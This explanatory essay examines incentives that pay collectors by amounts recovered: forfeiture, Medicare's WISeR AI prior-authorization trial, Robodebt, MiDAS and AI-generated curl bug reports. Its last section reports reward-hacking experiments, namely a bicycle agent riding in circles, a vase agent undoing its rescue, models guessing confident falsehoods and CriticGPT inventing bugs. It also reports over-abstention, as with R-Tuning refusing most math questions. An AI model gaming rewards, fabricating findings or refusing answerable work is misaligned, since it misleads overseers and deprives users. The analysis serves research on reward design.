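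Rewarding the collection of fines need not make the public less safe. *Policing for Profit*, which studies traffic enforcement in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, includes a model in which towns that keep more of the fines patrol more and drivers become more careful. In the model, the patrols that raise revenue also prevent accidents. Forfeiture may have made the roads less safe because it paid police to do work other than traffic enforcement.

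### States that removed the incentive

New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015. The state can still take property from people convicted of a crime, but the proceeds go to its general fund instead of the police, according to the Institute for Justice's *New Mexico Ended Civil Forfeiture* (2024). Opponents had predicted more crime. McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter (2024), in *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?*, compared the state's monthly crime rates over nine years with those in other states and found that New Mexico's did not get worse. Arrest rates did not fall either, according to the Institute for Justice's *Study Shows New Mexico's Civil Forfeiture Reform Did Not Affect Crime Rates* (2024).

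All three authors worked for the Institute for Justice, a legal group that sues governments over forfeiture, so they had an interest in the result. WFDD's *New Mexico Ended Civil Asset Forfeiture. Why Then Is It Still Happening?* reports that some New Mexico cities continued to seize property after the ban, which would make any effect harder to detect.

The finding seems to conflict with the 17% fall in crime after 1984, but both could be correct. Kantor and colleagues found that the effect was already shrinking by the early 1990s, possibly because criminals learned they had overestimated the risk of losing their property. Other parts of the 1984 act might also have caused much of the original fall. In either case, forfeiture would have been doing little to reduce crime in New Mexico by 2015.

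Partial reforms worked less well because police found ways around them. Eleven states and the District of Columbia have tried to limit equitable sharing, according to the Institute for Justice's *Evaluating Efforts to Reform Equitable Sharing*. Six generally barred police from using the federal program for property worth less than a set minimum, such as $50,000. Police in those states still sent the program 4,415 items worth less than the minimum, often under exceptions for cases with federal involvement. In four of the states, the share of these smaller seizures made with a warrant rose from 28% to 56%, which suggests police changed their methods to qualify.

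Only New Mexico and the District of Columbia ended their police departments' participation, by requiring any money from the program to go to the general fund. But federal rules require that money to benefit the participating department. Because police could no longer keep the money, they had nothing to gain from an exception.

### Why the results differ

The Medicare audits have the strongest evidence of an overall gain, largely because of what hospitals could do to avoid them. A hospital's cheapest protection was to stop making doubtful short admissions, which was what Medicare wanted. In Punjab, the cheapest protection for most owners was a larger bribe, which did nothing for the government. Someone who carries cash for an innocent reason can avoid forfeiture only by not carrying it.

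The risk of paying collectors for what they recover also depends on their other duties. A Medicare auditor that spends more time on short stays may neglect underpayments. Paying police departments for one kind of case puts more at risk, because they also patrol highways and investigate robberies.

A hospital can also defend itself better than most people who lose property to the police. It has lawyers, billing staff and five levels of appeal, and it can learn what the auditor will challenge because it deals with the same one year after year. In Chicago data that Kantor and colleagues cite, seizures were mostly in poor and minority neighborhoods and had a median value of just over $1,000, so hiring a lawyer could cost more than the property was worth.

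Within each region, Medicare's auditors reviewed a larger share of admissions at small and rural hospitals, and these hospitals also cut their admissions more when audits increased. Shi found that heavily audited hospitals near the borders were no more likely to close in later years. She did not measure whether the small ones gave up more claims they could have won. The audits saved money on average, but the burden could still have fallen mainly on the hospitals least able to dispute it.

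## AI systems already judged by money recovered or saved

In January 2026 Medicare began paying technology companies a share of what it saves when they refuse requests for treatment. The six-year trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI and other software. The trial is limited to treatments Medicare considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

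A doctor can ask the company for approval before giving the treatment, a step called prior authorization. A doctor who treats first must wait for Medicare's payment while the company reviews the bill. Medicare had seldom required prior authorization before. In 2023 it applied to less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on doctors' services and outpatient care (Part B), according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

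### How a refusal becomes a payment

For each refused request that qualifies, CMS pays the company

B × (1 − d) × 25% × q.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) defines B as the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient had the treatment. It includes most other items on the same bill but not the patient's share. The discount, d, is the share of bills for the treatment that Medicare's ordinary bill processors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because the processors would have stopped some of the spending anyway. The quality multiplier, q, is based partly on speed and on audits of the company's decisions.

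Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 3%, the example discount in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025).

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | 100% | $242.50 |
| 60 to 84 | 95% | $230.38 |
| Below 60 | 90% | $218.25 |

A company that falls from the top band to the bottom loses $24.25 per refusal and could make up the loss by refusing about 11% more requests. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the program, and those threats probably matter more than the multiplier.

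The company earns nothing for a refusal if the doctor sends the request again within 120 days and gets approval. If a doctor or patient later wins an appeal, the company loses its payment, much as a recovery auditor refunds its fee. CMS also pays only once no matter how many times the company refuses the same request. Software may approve a request by itself, but a licensed clinician has to review every refusal.

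### Averted spending is an estimate

Unlike a recovery auditor's fee, a WISeR payment depends on averted spending, an estimate of what Medicare would have spent if the company had approved the request. CMS acknowledges in a footnote that nobody knows what a doctor would have billed for a treatment that never happened. The benchmark provides an estimate of that price, but it can't show what the patient did after the request was denied.

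Suppose a company refuses 100 requests for a $1,000 treatment, and the patients fare as follows.

| After the refusal | Patients | Counted as averted | Actually saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor resubmits and gets approval | 40 | $0 | $0 |
| Goes without treatment that was unnecessary | 25 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Goes without treatment that was needed | 15 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Has another treatment costing $600 | 10 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
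| Asks again after 120 days and gets approval | 10 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | 100 | $60,000 | $44,000 |

After the 3% discount, the company earns $14,550. It earns as much for a patient who gives up on needed care as for one who is better off without the treatment. When nobody contests a recovery auditor's mistake, a hospital loses money, but an uncontested mistake under WISeR may leave a patient in pain for months.

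The 10 patients in the last group count as savings because of how CMS defines a resubmission. CMS treats a request as new if it is made more than 120 days after the first decision or comes from a different doctor. CMS's list of reasons to cancel the payment for the old refusal doesn't include approval of the new request. If the company refuses the new request too, it can earn a second payment even though Medicare avoided at most one treatment.

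The discount is also likely to be too small. Suppose doctors request 100 treatments and the ordinary processors would have denied three of the bills. The company refuses 20 requests, including those three, so it adds 17 refusals. CMS takes 3% off all 20, which leaves 19.4 rather than 17. The processors and the company apply the same coverage rules, so their refusals should overlap more than a flat 3% allows for.

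CMS has firmer figures when a doctor treats the patient first, because the company then reviews an actual bill and the company's payment depends on the amount it denies.

### When a wrong refusal would pay

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules discourage wrong refusals. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with a clinician, all at the company's expense. A company that refuses a valid request may therefore have to review it twice and still earn nothing.

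Whether that is enough depends on how many doctors resubmit. Suppose a clinician's review costs the company $40, a resubmission costs another $60, and every doctor who resubmits a valid request succeeds. With a payment of $242.50, refusing a valid request makes money if fewer than about 67% of doctors resubmit. For an implant with a $20,000 benchmark, the payment is $4,850 and the break-even point rises to 98%. The costs are invented, but the example shows that the safeguard is weakest for the most expensive treatments, unless doctors resubmit those requests more often.

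Appeals add little protection for patients who haven't been treated. A doctor cannot appeal a refusal of prior authorization, only the denial of a claim for treatment she has already provided. Before treating the patient, she must warn them in writing that Medicare is unlikely to pay, and few patients will agree to an expensive implant after that warning. A low reversal rate on appeal would therefore be even weaker evidence of accuracy here than it is for recovery auditors.

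Doctors become exempt from the system for a year or more if the company approves at least 90% of their requests over an assessment period, with a minimum of 10 requests. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. Exemptions spare careful doctors the paperwork, but they also stop the company from earning anything from those doctors. If a doctor sends 20 valid requests, the company could keep her in the program by refusing three. There is no evidence that any company has done this, and CMS's audits might catch it.

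According to a question-and-answer sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey, companies "will be financially penalized for inappropriate denials." The payment formula includes the quality multiplier and the loss of the payment, but no charge for an individual wrong denial. In the terms used for auditors, it has a fee refund but no reversal penalty.

### The case for and against

CMS makes a reasonable case for reviewing these treatments. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so doctors have their own one-sided incentive to treat more. Unnecessary surgery can also injure patients. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also points to an earlier program that required prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides. An evaluation found that the program did not increase emergency visits, hospital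 stays or deaths. For WISeR, CMS tried to choose treatments that patients could safely wait for.

The ambulance result supports prior authorization but not the way WISeR pays for it. Medicare pays the contractors that normally process its bills for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. WISeR introduced prior authorization, AI and payment by a share of savings in all six states at once, so their effects are hard to separate. CMS could have learned more by paying reviewers their costs in three of the states and a share of savings in the other three.

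A WISeR company both argues for refusing a request and decides whether to refuse it. The company earns money by refusing and the doctor by treating, so one could defend the arrangement with Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which two opposed advocates uncover more than one neutral investigator. But in that model a third party weighs the evidence. According to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office concluded in May 2026 that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies. The patient, who has the most at stake, depends on the doctor's willingness to spend unpaid time on the request.

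Critics have focused on that burden. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) argues that WISeR has put up administrative barriers and delayed critical care instead of reducing waste. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) described the trial as "horrendous".

### Delays in the first months

Much of what is known about how WISeR operates comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March. In September the group published about 1,000 pages of CMS records. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients.

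Further documents released in October show that CMS confronted four of the six companies by letter between January and March. The agreement gave companies three days to make an initial decision, but in early February Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Later that month CMS learned that Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. CMS threatened to withhold pay from Innovaccer in Ohio after it missed an extended deadline for opening its website for requests. CMS also wrote to Virtix Health in Washington about incomplete decision letters and patterns of denials that the agency found questionable.

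Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical decisions. These explanations are plausible for a program that began in six states on the same day. Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether anyone lost care they needed.

In an April survey of 16 hospitals by Washington state's hospital association, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals also said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. They have an interest in ending the program, but the CMS letters support their complaint about delays.

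*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that the records also showed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. We can't calculate a refusal rate without the number of requests, and neither figure measures how many refusals were wrong. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). As with the recovery auditors, the most useful data would come from checking a random sample.

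### Fewer procedures

In October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published the first study of WISeR's effects, by Neprash and Barnett. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the program's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the changes.

| Change in use | WISeR states | Other states |
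|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments covered by WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for WISeR but never added | −2% | +5% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, which suggests that prior authorization caused most of the fall in the covered treatments. The records include patients who aren't on Medicare, so if doctors changed only how they treated Medicare patients, the fall among those patients was larger than the table shows.

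Comparing states gives a better baseline than the payment formula does. Injections rose by 14% where WISeR did not apply, so a comparison with the year before would have missed most of the effect. The study also counts treatments that doctors never requested because they expected a refusal. The companies earn nothing for those, just as Medicare's recovery auditors earned nothing when hospitals stopped making doubtful admissions.

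The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what documents the companies wanted, or the early backlogs may have postponed treatments that patients had later. The companies could still be paid for refusals even if the total number of treatments returned to its earlier level.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* points out that the study couldn't establish whether patients needed the care they went without. The fall in use therefore doesn't settle the main dispute, which is whether most of the missing injections were useless, as CMS hopes, or many were for patients who gave up, as critics fear.

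### Congress leaves WISeR running

Opposition in Congress came from both parties at first. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the program running. That law expires on December 11, so opponents can try again to block funding in the next spending bill. According to Hanson, CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and treatments.

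### Robodebt: debts from averaged incomes

WISeR pays companies for each refusal. Two earlier automated systems, in Australia and Michigan, followed fixed rules and were neither trained nor paid based on the money they recovered. But the governments that ran them stood to gain from the debts the systems raised.

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked for welfare overpayments. From 2016 it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the yearly income evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the average.

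Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging her earnings over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she seems to have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. The system then bills her A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

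Staff had used averaging before automation, but they had also investigated discrepancies themselves. Automation let the government increase reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and it left recipients to disprove the debts. Some had to find payslips from several years earlier.

In successive budgets, the government counted on savings of several billion dollars. In July 2023, a Royal Commission reported that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and wind up. It also found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone.

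Appeals did not stop the averaging. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The department did not challenge the rulings, which applied only to the people who had appealed, and kept sending demands to everyone else. It stopped averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

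By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A class-action settlement approved in 2021 confirmed the refunds, canceled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence of what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

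### MiDAS: automated findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period and treat the mismatch with her weekly reports as a false statement. It sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't reply within about 10 days, it could issue a fraud finding against her without anyone at the agency reviewing the case.

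A worker found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. Someone accused of fraudulently collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made with no human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another group of about 31,000 findings, and about 44% of those were wrong. The cases in the two groups may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate shows that some human involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable, which is relevant to WISeR's rule that a clinician must review each refusal.

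Penalties and interest went into a fund that the agency used for its administration. The fund's balance grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016, and legislators took some of it to help balance the state budget. The software had no stake in the fund, and there is no proof that officials designed the software to fill it. But the growing balance gave officials less reason to ask whether so many workers had committed fraud. The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

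### AI-written bug reports at curl

In bug bounties, by contrast, outsiders use AI to claim money from an organization. The free program curl transfers data over the internet and is installed on billions of devices. From 2019, its small team of maintainers paid anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000.

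Language models made it easy to write a report that looked expert. Stenberg estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of reports were AI-written nonsense. The share of reports that turned out to be real security flaws fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and a few hours on every report. If three people spend an hour each on a report and one report in 20 is real, the team spends 60 hours for each flaw it confirms. At the earlier rate of 15%, it would have spent 20 hours.

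The senders bore almost none of this burden. Suppose a report takes $1 of computing and a few minutes to produce, and a real flaw earns $1,000. If we ignore the sender's time, a report is worth sending whenever it has more than a 0.1% chance of being right. The bounty was stricter than a Medicare auditor's contract, because the maintainers checked every report and a false one never earned a reward. Reports still flooded in because they cost so little to produce that even a tiny chance of a reward made them worth sending.

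The team ended the payments at the end of January 2026. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to send unresearched reports. The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. This threat is a reversal penalty on reputation, though it does little to deter someone who can open a new account.

Other projects restricted who could report and how. Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser, began requiring reporters to have a minimum reputation score on the platform that handles its reports. This rewards past accuracy, but it can shut out a newcomer who has found a real flaw. The web framework Django requires reporters to disclose their use of AI and check its findings before submitting them.

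A refundable deposit would make senders pay for false reports. If they lost $50 for each one, the earlier $1,000 reward would be worth pursuing only when a report had at least about a 5% chance of being right. A project that wants half of its reports to be real would need a deposit about as large as the reward, which many honest volunteers could not afford.

Banning AI would also have deprived curl of some useful reports. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search curl's code and sent the maintainers a long list of possible faults, which led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg praised the work. Rogers had checked the tools' output before sending it, which the bounty gave other senders little reason to do.

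## Experiments on agents trained with one-sided rewards

Nobody outside a WISeR company can tell whether the fee influenced its refusal of a particular request. In a training experiment, researchers can change the reward alone and measure how the agent's behavior changes. The earliest experiments used simulated worlds small enough for a person to follow every move. Later ones used language models that answer questions or look for bugs.

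### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may take a very long time to reach the goal by chance, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm explained that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's slides on the work of Ng and colleagues).

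Suppose the agent earns one point for each meter it gets closer to a goal one kilometer away and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 meters, it gets about 60 meters closer during half of each lap and loses that ground during the other half. It earns about 60 points per lap, so after 17 laps it has earned more for progress than it would have by riding straight to the goal. The agent learned this cycle of loss and repair by trial and error, so an optimizer can manufacture recovery without a plan or even an understanding of the scheme.

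Later designers closed this loophole in different ways. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a navigation task for testing safe reinforcement learning, the agent gains points for moving closer to the goal and loses them at the same rate for moving away, so a full lap earns nothing. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that navigates through panoramic street images. Within 200 meters of the goal, the agent gets rewards before arriving, but only while it is getting closer and only once at each place.

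Rewarding each place only once prevents endless laps but leaves a smaller loophole, because a longer route can pass more places. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points. Under that agent's formula, passing places 180, 150 and 120 meters from the goal earns 2, 5 and 8 points, or 15 in total. A detour that first passes a place 190 meters away earns one more point. An insurer that paid an auditor only once for each billing fault would have a similar problem, because the auditor could still earn more by letting the fault grow.

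*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) includes the bicycle among cases in which designers rewarded a means as if it were the end. Riding toward the goal is useful because it leads to arriving. Recovering overpayments is likewise a means of getting payments right, and an agent can recover many of them without making payments any more accurate.

### Putting the vase back on the belt

A penalty meant to make an agent careful can also lead it to undo a rescue. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small grid world in which a vase sits on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

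With no penalty for side effects, the agent scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best behavior and 0 is the unwanted one, so the reward for the rescue did not by itself teach the agent to put the vase back. The unwanted behavior appeared when Krakovna and colleagues subtracted points for side effects, measured as the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline.

One natural baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In that world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it keeps the vase safe for 18 more steps, it loses 36 points and has 14 of the 50 left. If it puts the vase back on the belt after two steps, it loses about 4 points and has 46 left. In the experiment, agents penalized against this baseline took the vase off,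 collected the reward and put the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues tried two other baselines, the starting state and "stepwise inaction". Stepwise inaction is the world as it would have been if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. They also ran a second task, in which a belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person and the agent only had to walk to a goal. The table shows results for one of their measures of difference, which puts the largest penalties on actions that make other situations harder to reach.

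| Baseline | Vase task | Sushi task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Leaves the vase safe | Takes the sushi away |
| Agent never acted | Puts the vase back on the belt | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Agent skipped its last action | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the sushi alone |

Using the starting state as the baseline worked for the vase but failed for the sushi. A person eating the dish changes that state, so the agent prevented the meal to avoid the penalty. Stepwise inaction avoided both problems. It penalizes the agent once for taking the vase off the belt, at the moment of the rescue, so putting the vase back would not avoid any further penalty.

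The choice of baseline matters for recovery work because a designer who wants to subtract what would have happened anyway needs one too. If an agent corrected a hospital's bills and then lost points every month because the bills differed from what they would have been, it could gain by restoring the errors. Penalizing each action once for its own consequences removes that incentive, but it requires predicting those consequences. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator of their grid world, whereas an insurer has no such model of its hospitals.

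Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so by that standard spilling coffee in the car does no harm.

A third task tested whether the penalty reflected how much damage the agent did. The agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to the side, where it could still be moved. One measure of difference gave both pushes the maximum penalty because neither could be exactly undone, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. Medicare's accuracy score has a similar weakness, because a wrong $5,000 claim lowers it no more than a wrong $50 claim.

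The bicycle and grid worlds are now mainly of historical interest. Their agents started with no knowledge of the world and learned over thousands of attempts. The experiments show clearly how a reward or penalty can make a bad action worthwhile, but we can't infer from them how often a modern AI agent would find that action.

### Why a free guess is worth making

On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, a guess can only help. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring is one reason language models state plausible falsehoods. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

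Developers want their models to do well on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten such tests and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know." One of those nine tests grades software fixes, so the problem isn't limited to trivia. A model that admits uncertainty will score lower on such tests than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

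A fee refund makes guessing free in the same way, and an auditor also gets paid for the wrong guesses that appeals miss.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is

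p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

This is the reversal penalty from the auditor model when appeals reverse every wrong claim and filing costs nothing. For an auditor that earns a $1,250 fee, a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of three times the fee, or $3,750. If appeals reverse only half of the wrong claims, the penalty must be $8,750.

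Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. A model given the threshold can adjust its caution, and a tester can ask the same questions at several thresholds to check whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake does, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on who uses the answer and for what. An insurer that uses an agent for a single job is better placed to estimate that harm.

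### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues offer only an argument and a survey of tests. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure how much a penalty changes a trained model. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on one collection of factual questions and tested them on that collection and three others. In some runs the models also received documents retrieved by a search, which might not contain the answer.

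Wei and colleagues compared a binary reward with a ternary one. Both gave 1 point for a correct answer and took away 1 point for a wrong one. The binary reward also took away 1 point for "I don't know," while the ternary reward gave zero. Because the binary reward penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer, guessing again carries no extra penalty.

The training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know." Under the binary reward, all four score −1, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Under the ternary reward, "I don't know" scores 0, which is above the group's average of −0.75, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar questions.

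If the model instead gives two correct answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know," the average reward is 0.25. The reward for abstaining is below that average, so the model becomes less likely to abstain. The ternary reward therefore encourages answering when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which matches Kalai and colleagues' 50% threshold.

The table shows averages over the four collections for two of the four combinations of model and documents. Precision here is the share of the answers the model gave that were correct.

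| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
| Qwen without documents, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

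In all four combinations, training with the ternary reward cut wrong answers by 61% to 79%. The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention and always produced the most correct answers of the three. A developer who counted only correct answers would have chosen it every time, even though Qwen answered 71% of the questions wrong after training with it. Someone who judges a recovery agent only by the valid claims it files could make the same mistake.

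Wei and colleagues also tested Llama on questions that almost no version of the model could answer. After training with the ternary reward, it abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong. The version trained with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. The ternary reward had taught the model something about which questions it couldn't answer, in addition to a general reluctance to answer.

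### When a model declines too much

Without documents, Qwen also gave about 18% fewer correct answers after training with the ternary reward than before. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, and abstaining is better than guessing. But the loss was large on MuSiQue, the hardest collection, whose questions take several steps to answer. Qwen abstained on 91% of them, and the share it answered correctly fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Even then, only 40% of the answers it gave were right.

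Wei and colleagues varied the reward for "I don't know" to see whether zero was the best choice. These results are for Llama when it was given documents and tested on the collection it was trained on. The second column, calculated from the rewards, gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
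|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a bonus for abstaining makes the model abstain too much. They base this on the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which weights the two equally. If wrong answers counted three times as much, the scores would be −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and the bonus would be the best of the three. A designer therefore can't tell whether an agent is too cautious without deciding how much worse a wrong claim is than a missed one.

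Another method in the same study, R-Tuning, clearly failed. It is an earlier technique that doesn't use a reward. In their version, Wei and colleagues had the model attempt each training question 256 times, then trained it to say "I don't know" to every question it had never answered correctly. A model trained this way abstained 91.3% of the time on a test of school mathematics, which was unlike the training questions.

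| Mathematics test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Ternary reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning had the lowest error rate of the three but also the worst precision, at about 27%. Anyone who looked only at errors would have preferred a model that had stopped solving math problems. An insurer that judged its agent by the number of successful appeals against it could similarly be misled by an agent that filed hardly any claims.

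Wei and colleagues also tried adding a reward for abstaining on the questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This helped with the binary reward but slightly worsened the overall score with the ternary reward. They think the score worsened because the list of failed questions was fixed before training, while the model kept learning. A fixed list of claims that an agent should leave alone could become outdated in the same way.

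A penalty for errors might also lead an agent to concentrate on easy cases. The models in these tests were given their questions but could decline to answer them. After training with the ternary reward, Qwen without documents answered 48.5% of the questions in a set of simple factual ones but only 8.9% of the harder ones in MuSiQue. An agent that picks its own files could go further and spend its time on duplicate bills, which are easy to prove but which the insurer's own software might have caught anyway. Such an agent would have high precision but add little to what the insurer recovers.

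### Models that find bugs and invent them

Looking for errors in computer code is closer to an auditor's work than answering trivia is, because the model decides how many faults to report. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an early model for this task, CriticGPT, at OpenAI. To get code with known faults, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

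CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than programmers who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. It also reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints far more often than the programmers did.

CriticGPT's false alarms are weaker evidence about one-sided rewards than they might seem, because McAleese and colleagues had told the raters to prefer accurate and concise critiques. The training reward therefore penalized false alarms, and it seems to have reduced them, though not to the human level. CriticGPT raised fewer false or trivial complaints than ordinary ChatGPT did when reviewing the same code. Reinforcement learning on its own made the critic more precise but, in one test, less thorough than ChatGPT.

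The final step in CriticGPT's design looks more like a commission. For each program, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticized.

Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 1.0 and criticizes two passages, while another has a rating of 0.7 and criticizes five. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the system picks the first critique, by 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, it picks the second, by 1.7 to 1.4. As McAleese and colleagues raised the bonus, the critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more false ones. The model did not change, so a bonus per claim can lower precision even if it affects only which of an agent's drafts the system chooses.

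McAleese and colleagues could choose a point along this trade-off but didn't know which was best. The best point depends on how harmful a missed bug is compared with an hour spent looking for one that doesn't exist, and they had no measure of either harm.

Human review reduced the number of invented problems in CriticGPT's critiques. Programmers who started from its comments often deleted some of them, and the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own. These critiques still contained more invented problems than those by programmers working alone. Michigan's fraud findings, by contrast, were often wrong even when staff took part. The programmers could run the code and look things up, so a reviewer's time and access to evidence may matter more than whether a human is formally involved.

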